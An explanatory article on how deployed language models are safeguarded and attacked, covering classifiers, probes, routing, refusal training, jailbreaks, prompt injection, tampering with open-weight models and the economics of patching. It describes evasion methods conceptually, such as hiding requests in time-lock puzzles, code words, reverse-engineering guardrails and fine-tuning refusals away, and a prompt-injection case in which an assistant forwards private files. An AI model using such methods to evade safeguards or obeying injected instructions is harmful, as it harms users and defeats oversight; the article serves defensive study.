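# The arms race between language model safeguards and the attacks on them

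## How deployed language models are protected and attacked

Safeguards on a language model are measures that keep it from helping with harmful tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use several at once. Some are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, while others come from training the model itself. People who want the blocked help look for ways around both kinds, and developers fix the weaknesses they learn about.

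A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training (billions of them in a large model). In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of material to turn it into an assistant. The part of fine-tuning that teaches the assistant to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, describes this kind of training as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it. Developers therefore add separate screening programs, which the paper describes as standard for the most advanced models.

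Most people use these models through a hosted service. The weights stay on the company's computers, users send requests over the internet, and the company can put any safeguards it likes between the users and the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fairly typical arrangement: the company trains the model on examples of correct refusals, gives it a fixed text restating the safety policy, and filters the input.

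### One request through a hosted model

A virologist and someone planning to harm people might use the same words to ask a hosted chatbot why an experiment on a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safeguards on a model released in September 2026, gives this sort of troubleshooting as an example of help the company restricts for ordinary users.

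The company puts a system prompt before the user's question. This text describes the product and how the model should behave in it, including what to refuse. The system prompt cannot inspect or block anything, so it works only as far as the model follows it. It can change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that add instructions to the system prompt when a user seems to want spam or malware.

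A classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or not. The first classifier checks the prompt, often together with the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier checks only whether the content involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and sends any that does to a slower, more careful model. Other systems block disallowed prompts at this point, before the main model runs. Screening prompts can miss harmful requests because a prompt may reveal little. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a design in which a classifier sorted the 300 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and passed those it judged safe to the model with no further defence. It judged 116 of them safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design.

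Then the model reads the system prompt and the conversation as a single sequence of text and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Refusal training takes effect at this stage, so the model may decline or answer in safe generalities. The model can also use far more computation than the filters. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter has to accept or reject text quickly after a fairly shallow reading, while the model may reason about the same text at length, and that many jailbreaks exploit this difference.

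The answer reaches the user as a stream, so the company has to screen it while the model is still writing. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check reviews the content, then either sends the rest of the answer or blocks it. The slower model mentioned above also runs at this stage. It classifies the response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high.

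The advantage of screening answers is that the classifier can examine the help the model gives, but it does better when it also sees the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer about food flavourings that looks harmless on its own. In the prompt, the user had made "food flavourings" a code word for chemical ingredients.

In the last stage, developers review the user's account. They can learn little about a user from one question about a failed virus experiment, but may learn a good deal from a month of questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company therefore also runs classifiers on past conversations, and these can outperform the real-time ones because no user is waiting for the result. They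 run too late to block an answer, but they can flag the account. OpenAI, for example, may monitor a flagged account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, cut off its access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it.

All of this depends on keeping records and linking them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Anthropic's Fable 5 must accept 30 days' retention of their data. OpenAI describes a related gap in a different monitor, which watches for Astra acting outside its user's instructions. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot combine them into a full record or pause the conversation automatically.

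OpenAI's programme for life-science organisations relaxes some restrictions for those that pass its vetting, so a genuine virologist with a failing experiment may get help that would otherwise be blocked. The programme keeps the monitoring in place and never opens the highest-risk categories.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. Using several safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report found that developers were adopting it to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails.

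### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), put this formally. They treat the model as a function $M$ from prompts to responses. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would refuse, and applies some transformation $T$ to it:

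$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j).$$

The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the response $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge must use the original prompt because the transformation $T$ may have disguised the intent beyond recognition. $T$ can be almost anything, and the survey's classes include role play and persuasion, long conversations that move gradually towards the target, unusual languages or encodings, and automated searches in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Most of the methods need only the access any customer has.

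A jailbreak matters more when it works on many questions. If a weapons project requires dozens of answers, a method that works on only one question is little help to an attacker. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, but studies define this differently. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that succeed. Other studies count the share of target requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, which rises with the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report's update found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, then $1-(1-p)^{10} \approx 0.5$, so $p$ would be about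 7%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, but one paper could still accurately report a 7% success rate and another 50% for the same attack. OpenAI uses the stricter standard in its tests of Astra against attackers that adjust over several turns, where the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the budget.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. For instance, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might forward private files to a stranger. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is much closer to a jailbreak.

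The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as text of the same kind. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that training lowers the risk but cannot guarantee that a model will separate data from instructions in every context. It recommends controls that do not rely on the model's judgement wherever they are sufficient: narrow permissions for tools, sealed environments for running code, and human approval for irreversible actions. An assistant without permission to send mail cannot forward the files, even if a classifier fails to recognise the attack.

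### Open-weight models

Apart from the model's own refusal, every stage in the virologist's story exists because the company running the service chooses to include it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without the other stages, though a well-meaning operator can still build safeguards around it. For example, the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* puts markers around the user's text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The same model then checks its answer in a fresh context, and the wrapper replaces the answer with a refusal if the check finds harm.

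Someone who wants to use an open-weight model for harm will not install safeguards around it. They can also tamper with whatever protection is built into the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples or altering its activations while it runs. There is also no account to ban. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. The November 2025 update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so safeguards on a hosted service may help for only a limited time before similar capabilities are available for download.

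### Where the model ends

Researchers distinguish between a model and its external defences in roughly the same way. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, describe external defences as filtering inputs or outputs without altering the weights. Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, contrast external filters with the model's internals, meaning its architecture and weights.

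Notation makes the line exact. Write $M_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. A defence outside the model is a function wrapped around $M_\theta$. In the simplest case it has a part $f$ that acts on the prompt $x$ and a part $g$ that acts on the answer:

$$F(x) = g\big(x,\; M_\theta(f(x))\big).$$

Adding the system prompt and screening the prompt belong to $f$, and screening the answer belongs to $g$. The weights $\theta$ are the same with the wrapper as without it, and anyone who controls the system can delete $f$ and $g$ and have the bare model back. A defence in the weights changes the parameters:

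$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta' = \theta + \Delta, \qquad F(x) = M_{\theta'}(x).$$

Undoing a defence built into a model's weights requires changing the weights again or obtaining the old ones, because there is no separate component to remove. As a rough test, a protection is in the weights if it would still be there after copying them to another computer.

Real products do both, so a wrapper sits around $M_{\theta'}$. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an unusually clear example, in which two products have identical weights but different safeguards around them. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Developers can also revise a wrapper without retraining the model inside it. In August 2026, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote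 the rules behind one classifier and retrained that classifier, and in testing the number of biology requests diverted to another model fell by about 85%.

Some safeguards are hard to classify as inside or outside the model. The system prompt is part of $f$, so it is outside the model, but its effect depends on the model having been trained to follow instructions and continuing to follow them while it reads the attacker's text. That effect can be large. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1's underlying model, with the production classifiers off. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% in the company's own app, with the system prompt. False refusals, the blocking of harmless requests, rose from zero to 0.34%.

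A probe, such as those that pause Astra's answers, is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. Including probes requires giving $g$ a further input, the activations $a_\theta(x)$. A probe does not change the weights and the operator can switch it off, so by the definition it is an outside safeguard. Another survey called *SoK* (2025), on prompt security, also groups the inspection of a model's inner state with the screening of inputs and outputs, separately from training. Xu and colleagues instead divide defenders by the access they need, which groups monitoring a model's internals with fine-tuning it. Pan and colleagues classify some interventions in how a model picks its next word as internal, although these do not change the weights.

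Unlike a text filter, a probe depends on the model it monitors, and OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers again for each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that such monitors are often harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's own computation. The argument that outside defences fail because they understand less than the model does is therefore weaker against a probe than against a text filter.

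Routing looks like the strangest case and turns out to be simple. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, on most interfaces an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With $c(x)=1$ for a flagged request and $\phi$ for the older model's weights,

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} M_{\theta}(x) & \text{if } c(x)=0,\\ M_{\phi}(x) & \text{if } c(x)=1. \end{cases}$$

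This defence leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so it is an outside defence, with a second model in its wrapper. Unusually, a flagged attacker is limited by that model's weaker abilities and not just by a refusal. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 does almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the tests consistently trigger the classifiers. An attacker who avoids triggering the classifiers still reaches the stronger model.

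One safeguard on Astra is partly in the model's weights and partly outside them. OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter boundary, refusing a wider range of borderline requests, and *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company uses this boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk. A copy of the weights would include the stricter behaviour but not the list of those accounts.

### What a defence in the weights can be

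The phrase "in the weights" covers safeguards that stop quite different attackers. Most commonly, it means that the model has been trained to refuse, so that its output $M_{\theta'}(x)$ for a harmful prompt $x$ is a refusal. The weights generally still contain the knowledge needed to answer. OpenAI measures some of Astra's more dangerous biological skills on a "helpful-only" version, because it trained the ordinary model to refuse in many of those areas. A jailbreak is a different prompt for which the same weights give the answer. A model can be very hard to jailbreak and still offer little resistance to someone who has the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away.

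A safeguard that survives tampering has to meet a harder condition. For every change $\delta$ within the attacker's resources, the altered model $M_{\theta'+\delta}$ must still refuse, or else be of no use for the harmful task. An attacker with unlimited data, computing power and skill could train a new model from scratch, so a claim of tamper resistance is meaningful only if it states the limits on these resources. The condition always matters for open-weight models, because anyone can alter their weights, but it matters for hosted models mainly if somebody steals the weights. A good score against jailbreak prompts is no evidence that a model meets this condition.

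The remaining sense is that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the pretraining data, or remove it afterwards with a kind of fine-tuning called unlearning. If the knowledge is absent, rewording the prompt or lightly fine-tuning the model won't recover it, and the attacker has to supply it from somewhere else. Absence is hard to confirm, however, because a model that has unlearned a subject may answer every ordinary prompt the same way as one that has only learned not to talk about it. It can take an attempt at tampering to tell them apart.

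Removing knowledge from a model's weights also removes it for every user, including those with a legitimate need. Anthropic can offer Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted specialists from a single set of weights because the weights contain the knowledge and the restrictions are applied outside them. If Anthropic had removed the virology from the weights, a trusted-access programme would have nothing to unlock, and the virologist with the failing experiment would need a different model.

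## The argument for moving defences into the weights

A defence outside the model doesn't change what the model itself can do. Attackers can study the defence after the developer has settled on it, then choose their approach. Patching the hole they find stops that attack but not others of the same kind, so the attackers continue. A model trained to resist attacks has no separate defence to bypass, and the training should make many attacks harder at once. Developers who want to end the cycle should therefore build defences into the weights.

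Ball and Gluch make the boldest version of this argument, concluding that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. Xu and colleagues argue on practical grounds in *SoK* that a model fine-tuned on well-chosen safety data can resist a wide range of attacks without constant outside help and with almost no overhead per request. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) describe the arms race in detail in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, but the defence they say is losing is safety fine-tuning, which is itself in the weights. This is a problem for the argument, and it recurs at nearly every step.

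### The capability behind the filter

A filter leaves the model's capability in place, so whenever it misses an attack, the attacker gets the model's full help. Ball and Gluch offer a mathematical reason to expect misses. They consider a developer who puts a filter in front of an untrusted model. The developer can query the model while building the filter, but the filter cannot look inside the model when it runs. The filter must also be faster than the model, since a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

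The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that nobody can read it without first doing a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it and follow the instructions, but the filter has to decide sooner and cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. A second theorem shows that a filter screening the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, because the harm in an answer may be too hard to recognise.

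These proofs show only that such models exist, and Ball and Gluch concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way. Whether filters fail as badly with ordinary chatbots is an empirical question. The theorem about prompts also doesn't seem to apply to probes, since a probe reads the activations in which the model would be solving the puzzle. The theorems count against filters, but they don't show that training would do better.

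The more serious objection is that a trained refusal, like a filter, generally leaves the capability in place. This step of the argument therefore supports building models that lack the knowledge, or that nobody can cheaply retrain to use it, but not choosing refusal training over a filter. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers who try to build such models face a strictly stronger attacker, who can change the model as well as the prompt.

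Tampering experiments can show whether a defence has removed a capability from a particular model. Researchers would fine-tune the defended model on a small amount of harmful material and compare how much training it takes to restore the skill with how much it takes to teach it to a similar model that never had it. The capability is gone if the two amounts are close, but only hidden if a few examples bring it back.

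### Probing a fixed defence

The developer of a hosted model has to commit to a defence, and attackers can then query it for as long as they like. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that an attacker with modest resources can closely approximate a guardrail's policy from its responses alone. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems that feed retrieved documents to a model. It publishes the first layer's detectors in full and reports that the layer depended entirely on a single indicator, so anyone who noticed this could evade it without any optimisation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers systematically got past fixed filters in two public contests.

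A first illustration, with invented numbers, shows why persistence pays. Suppose each attempt has probability $p$ of getting through and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the chance of at least one success is 63%. An attacker who scripts the attempts and keeps trying would probably beat even a defence that fails only once in ten thousand attempts.

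An attacker who learns from failed attempts needs fewer of them than the formula predicts, but account bans make repeated attempts harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who suspends and then bans users for repeated suspicious requests, and checks identities so that banned users cannot easily return. If an account survives 20 attempts, the attacker in the illustration needs 500 accounts. The formula gives the same number of attempts for a trained refusal with the same $p$, and the bans that would limit those attempts are outside the model.

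Developers can also lower $p$ by adding layers. For a second illustration, suppose each of three layers misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that passes all three is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0125\%.$$

But layers tend to share weaknesses, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Suppose instead that an attack which passes the first layer has an even chance of passing each later one:

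$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25\%.$$

That is a hundred times more, so an attacker would need about 5,500 independent attempts for an even chance of breaking the first system and about 55 for the second. Resistance in the weights could therefore be worth having simply because it fails on different prompts from the filters, which supports adding it to the filters rather than replacing them.

Some evidence suggests that an outside guard can withstand probing if its developers train it to. *WARD* (2026) presents a guard for web agents, which are assistants that browse and act on websites. Its developers trained it against prompts aimed at the guard itself and against an attacker that adapts to it. In their tests, it caught nearly all malicious samples containing guard-targeted prompts. It also held up against adaptive attacks in tasks far from its training, such as summarisation and writing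 code. But these are the developers' own tests, and such tests have a poor record. In 2025, attacks designed for 12 published defences, including some in the weights, broke most of them.

Defences outside the model are also easier to keep changing. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* suggests changing a guardrail's decision boundaries over time, so that an attacker's copy of them goes out of date, and watching for sequences of queries that look like probing. Defences inside the model are mostly static, according to *JPU* (2026), and adapt poorly to new kinds of jailbreak. If attackers adapt after a defence is fixed, the defences that stay fixed longest are the most exposed.

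Clymer and colleagues propose a measurement that could decide this. Each member of a red team, a group authorised to attack the system, works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test, but adds a time penalty for each ban that would have happened, estimated from a separate exercise in getting round the identity checks. Researchers could draw these curves for a filtered model and a resistant one with the same rate of false refusals. If vulnerability to probing is peculiar to filters, red-teamers should speed up with practice against the filtered model and make much less progress against the resistant one.

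### One attack or its whole class

Criticism of patching as a defence predates chatbots. *Position* (2025), a paper on provable robustness in machine learning, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a specific attack, gives little protection against others, and is then defeated by one of them. Williams-King and colleagues add that bloggers have the resources to find and maintain working jailbreaks, while a new defence takes substantial effort. They cite one simple phrase that overrode the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

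Some patching methods are inherently narrow. Detection rules written for known attacks don't help when an attack takes a new form. Another approach compares new prompts with stored attacks, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that the system must encounter an attack before it can store it, and that such methods generalise weakly to variants.

How much this narrowness costs depends on how the attacks are related, which Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out exactly. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks and each round of testing turns up one of them at random. If a repair covers only the attack that testing found, the expected number of rounds needed to repair everything is

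$$N\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N\right).$$

If the attacks fall into $m$ equal families and one repair covers a whole family, $m$ replaces $N$ throughout. A thousand attacks would then take about 29 rounds with ten families, compared with about 7,500 when each repair covers only one attack.

The best evidence that repairs outside the model can cover families of attacks comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They gave their system one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations per strategy, aimed at various harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on these and on harmless prompts. The success rate, meaning the share of new attempts that drew a harmful answer, fell by 99.6% on fresh attacks using the same strategies, averaged over three protected models.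 It fell by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as the same strategy with an added encoding. The imitations accounted for much of the drop, since the average success rate over both kinds of attack was about 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full set. False refusals rose only slightly.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports a more modest result for AI agents, which use tools as well as answering questions. The researchers wrote one patch for each family of attacks, targeting the condition that let those attacks work. One patch, for example, checked authorisation before a privileged action. All the patches sat outside the model, and across seven families they cut the attack success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. The success rates for two families, which relied on fictional framing and faked trust, remained about 33 points above the rest. Checks on actions may do little against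 attacks that change how the model interprets the situation.

So a patch can stop a class of attacks, at least when someone has correctly identified what those attacks have in common. But Peng and colleagues tested variants adapted from known strategies, and they note that an attacker who knew how the repair system worked might design an attack to exploit it.

Rando and colleagues observe that developers often patch narrowly, responding to a newly reported attack by adding filters or by fine-tuning the model against that specific attack. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) call rule-based filters brittle and warn that auxiliary classifiers add new places to attack, but they also find that training-based defences need continual updates as jailbreaks change. Further fine-tuning also sometimes weakens earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a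 growing collection of past attacks and harmless prompts, and accepting an update only if it blocks all of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts.

To test whether patches fail to generalise, researchers would need to hold back some variants of each attack, patch against the rest, and count how many of the held-back variants still work. They would also need to repeat the tests over time. Majumdar and Chavan call for studies of deployed systems that track whether repairs generalise and how often later updates bring old failures back. If a developer's patches still blocked whole classes of attack after a year, that would be strong evidence that patches can generalise.

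### Whether the attacks ever stop

Even if each patch closes off a family of attacks, there might always be another family. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who works at the US standards institute NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to try to prove that any finite set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. The paper's definition of a guardrail covers safety training as well as filters, so if the proof is right, moving defences into the weights would not solve the problem.

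The theorem is less threatening than it sounds, because the statement Vassilev shows to be uncheckable is about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, which has little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that stops every attack, since a filter that blocked everything would do so. Vassilev also accepts that updating the guardrails makes attackers' work harder, because the proof gives them no method for finding the prompts that get through.

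Majumdar and Chavan reach a more useful result by asking whether the set of possible attacks is growing. Suppose it is fixed at $N$, and testing finds each open attack with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in every round. If repairs work and later updates preserve them, the chance that any attack is still open after $t$ rounds is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t,$$

which shrinks towards zero. But developers keep giving models longer memories and more tools, and each extension makes new attacks possible. Then the developer eventually repairs any particular attack you care to name, and yet there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. No theorem from logic is needed for the arms race to continue. It is enough that the product keeps changing, and it changes whichever kind of defence protects it.

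An open hole is only a danger if somebody looks for it. In the same paper's economic model, the attacker gains $v$ per unit of time with a working exploit, searches with productivity $r$, and pays $c_A$ per unit of effort. The developer finds holes first at rate $m$ and repairs exploited ones at rate $\mu$. Searching stops being worthwhile when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

A developer can therefore discourage attackers by finding holes sooner or repairing them faster. For somebody who wants a chatbot to swear, $v$ is small, so the threshold may be easy to reach. A group trying to build a weapon may value access so highly that no realistic rate of repair would deter it. Resistance in the weights could help by lowering $r$, but a better classifier could also do this.

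The price of a working jailbreak would help show whether defences are improving. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. If prices kept rising while developers repaired and retrained their models, attackers would be losing ground. Steady low prices would support the claim that the cycle of attack and repair is continuing as before.

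### Resistance with no separate part

The positive argument for training is that the model that interprets a request also judges it. Ball and Gluch put this philosophically, claiming that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. A separate filter has to recognise a disguised request by itself, whereas a model that can interpret the request well enough to answer it has, in principle, the information it needs to refuse. If training ties refusal to the meaning of a request, rewording and translation should both stop working, so one improvement would make many attacks harder.

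So far, training has not reliably made models robust to attack. Peng and colleagues mention representation rerouting, a training method that steers the model's activations away from harmful output. It substantially improved robustness, but people publicly broke it within hours of its release. Xu and colleagues praise fine-tuning but observe that an attacker needs only one path while the defender must guard against many. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats adversarial training, or training the model on attacks, as the basic defence against jailbreaks, but acknowledges that total robustness may be impossible. Even without a separate filter, a model has a boundary between what it refuses and what it answers, and attackers can look for gaps in it.

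Williams-King and colleagues would say that developers start work on safety too late. They compare jailbreaks with memory-corruption bugs, in which a program runs an attacker's data as instructions or otherwise lets the attacker write to memory that only the program should change. Programmers have spent decades adding protections to C and C++, yet these bugs still make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Languages such as Rust largely avoid them because their compilers reject code that could contain them. On this view, safety fine-tuning resembles the protections added to C, because developers apply it to a finished model that can act on far more inputs than the fine-tuning covers.

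The comparison supports building safety in from the start, but memory safety has an exact definition, which is why a compiler can check it. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no such definition, so it is hard to see what the equivalent of Rust would be. They conclude that there is little hope at present of building defences for language models on principled foundations.

Progress against "many attacks at once" can mean raising the average effort an attack takes or raising the effort the easiest attack takes. Newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but most can still produce harmful answers under attack. An attacker needs only the easiest method that works. If training made nine of ten classes of attack a hundred times harder but left the easiest unchanged, the average difficulty would rise sharply, yet a well-informed attacker would need no more effort than before.

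A fair test would therefore have the same red team attack a model protected by filters and a model trained to resist attacks, using the same requests and with both models set to the same rate of false refusals. It should include types of attack that the developers did not train on, and compare the easiest successful attack on each model. If the easiest attack took much more effort on the trained model, that would be strong evidence for moving defences into the weights. If only the average effort were higher, that would suggest the training had covered just the attacks people already knew about.

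### Durability and speed of repair

Training a defence into the weights may make it much slower to repair. Developers have to fine-tune each model separately, and Xu and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing power, expertise and good data. A developer can often update a classifier without changing the main model.

A third illustration shows what is at stake. Suppose attackers need $D$ hours on average to discover a working jailbreak, the developer then needs $R$ hours to repair it, and the search starts again. The share of time for which the system is exposed is

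$$\frac{R}{D+R}.$$

Red-teaming exercises and incident records can supply real values, but the hours below are invented.

| Hours to discover | Hours to repair | Share of time exposed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 72 | 71% |
| 1,200 | 72 | 6% |
| 1,200 | 1,440 | 55% |
| 30 | 36 | 55% |
| 24,000 | 1,440 | 6% |

Making the defence forty times more durable cuts exposure from 71% to 6% if repair still takes three days. If the greater durability comes from training, and repair means 60 days of retraining, exposure rises to 55%. The developer could get the same result by repairing the original 30-hour defence in a day and a half. Exposure depends only on the ratio of repair time to durability, so a defence that takes twenty times as long to repair must last twenty times as long to keep exposure the same. For the more durable defence in the table, keeping exposure at 6% with 60-day repairs would mean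 lasting 24,000 hours, or nearly three years.

Retraining need not take 60 days. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer updates both the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours. The calculation also assumes that the developer learns of a jailbreak at once. If attackers keep a jailbreak secret for a month, that month counts as repair time, and patching it quickly afterwards makes little difference.

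For some harms, minimising the share of time a system is exposed is the wrong goal. Peng and colleagues say that rapid repair suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs sustained access. Somebody who needs dozens of answers over several weeks may lose the jailbreak halfway through. If one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs the first discovery to come as late as possible, because repairing the system quickly afterwards does little to help. Similarly, in one of Majumdar and Chavan's simulated cases, letting the developer invest in faster repair as well as in discovery more than halved the expected time that the system was compromised, but left the probability of a compromise at 0.58.

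Open-weight models are the extreme case because people who have downloaded one can keep it even after the developer releases a corrected version. $R$ is therefore infinite for these models, and the exposed share tends to 100% after the first successful attack, so a defence is useful only until then.

The developer of a hosted model can use both trained resistance and classifiers. When someone gets past the trained resistance, the developer can block the new attack with a classifier within days and retrain the model later. The most favourable realistic row in the table, with 1,200 hours to discover a jailbreak and 72 hours to repair it, may describe this combination, since training makes jailbreaks slow to find and a classifier lets the developer block them quickly.

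## What happens when attackers adapt to a defence

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can steal a design, leak it or work it out from how a system behaves, and replacing a design is much harder than changing a key. Security researchers judge other defences the same way, by how well they withstand an attacker who knows how they work. This assumption suits language models because researchers publish many defences in full, anybody can query a hosted model, and few safeguards have anything like a key.

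A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or adjusts the attacks with that defence in view. Write $S_D(a,s)=1$ if attack $a$ gets past defence $D$ in scenario $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ scenarios, the two tests measure

$$\text{static} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n S_D(a_i,s_i),\qquad \text{adaptive}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{a\in A_D} S_D(a,s_i),$$

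where $a_i$ is the listed attack for scenario $i$ and $A_D$ is the set of attacks the attacker tries against $D$. Nobody can try every possible attack, so the adaptive figure is only a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve. A high figure shows that the defence is weak, but a low one may only show that the attacker was.

*RAISED* (2026) trains AI agents to resist prompt injection. Its developers tested the method with an automated adaptive attack, but against most of the defended models the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness and claimed only that the method withstands static attacks.

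### The record of image classifiers

Researchers learned to distrust static tests of defences through work on image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, and the altered images are called adversarial examples. Researchers proposed many defences against these images, but others kept breaking the defences.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker unaware of it. An attack designed to evade the detector succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion to the images. Against attacks tailored to them, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

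Researchers claimed that the next round of defences could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Such attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the wrong label more likely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference worked by making the gradient useless. The standard attack then failed, but the images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and his colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly by approximating the missing gradient.

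A form of adversarial training, which builds the defence into the model's weights, did best on the photographs used to test most of the nine defences. At each training step, the computer searches for the most damaging pixel changes and trains the model on the results. The trained model still labelled 47% of attacked photographs correctly, but the training gave only limited protection against kinds of distortion it hadn't covered.

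By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen of these defences and broke them all. Developers had often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but each had to be tailored to its target, and the team concluded that this tailoring could not be automated.

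### Twelve defences for language models

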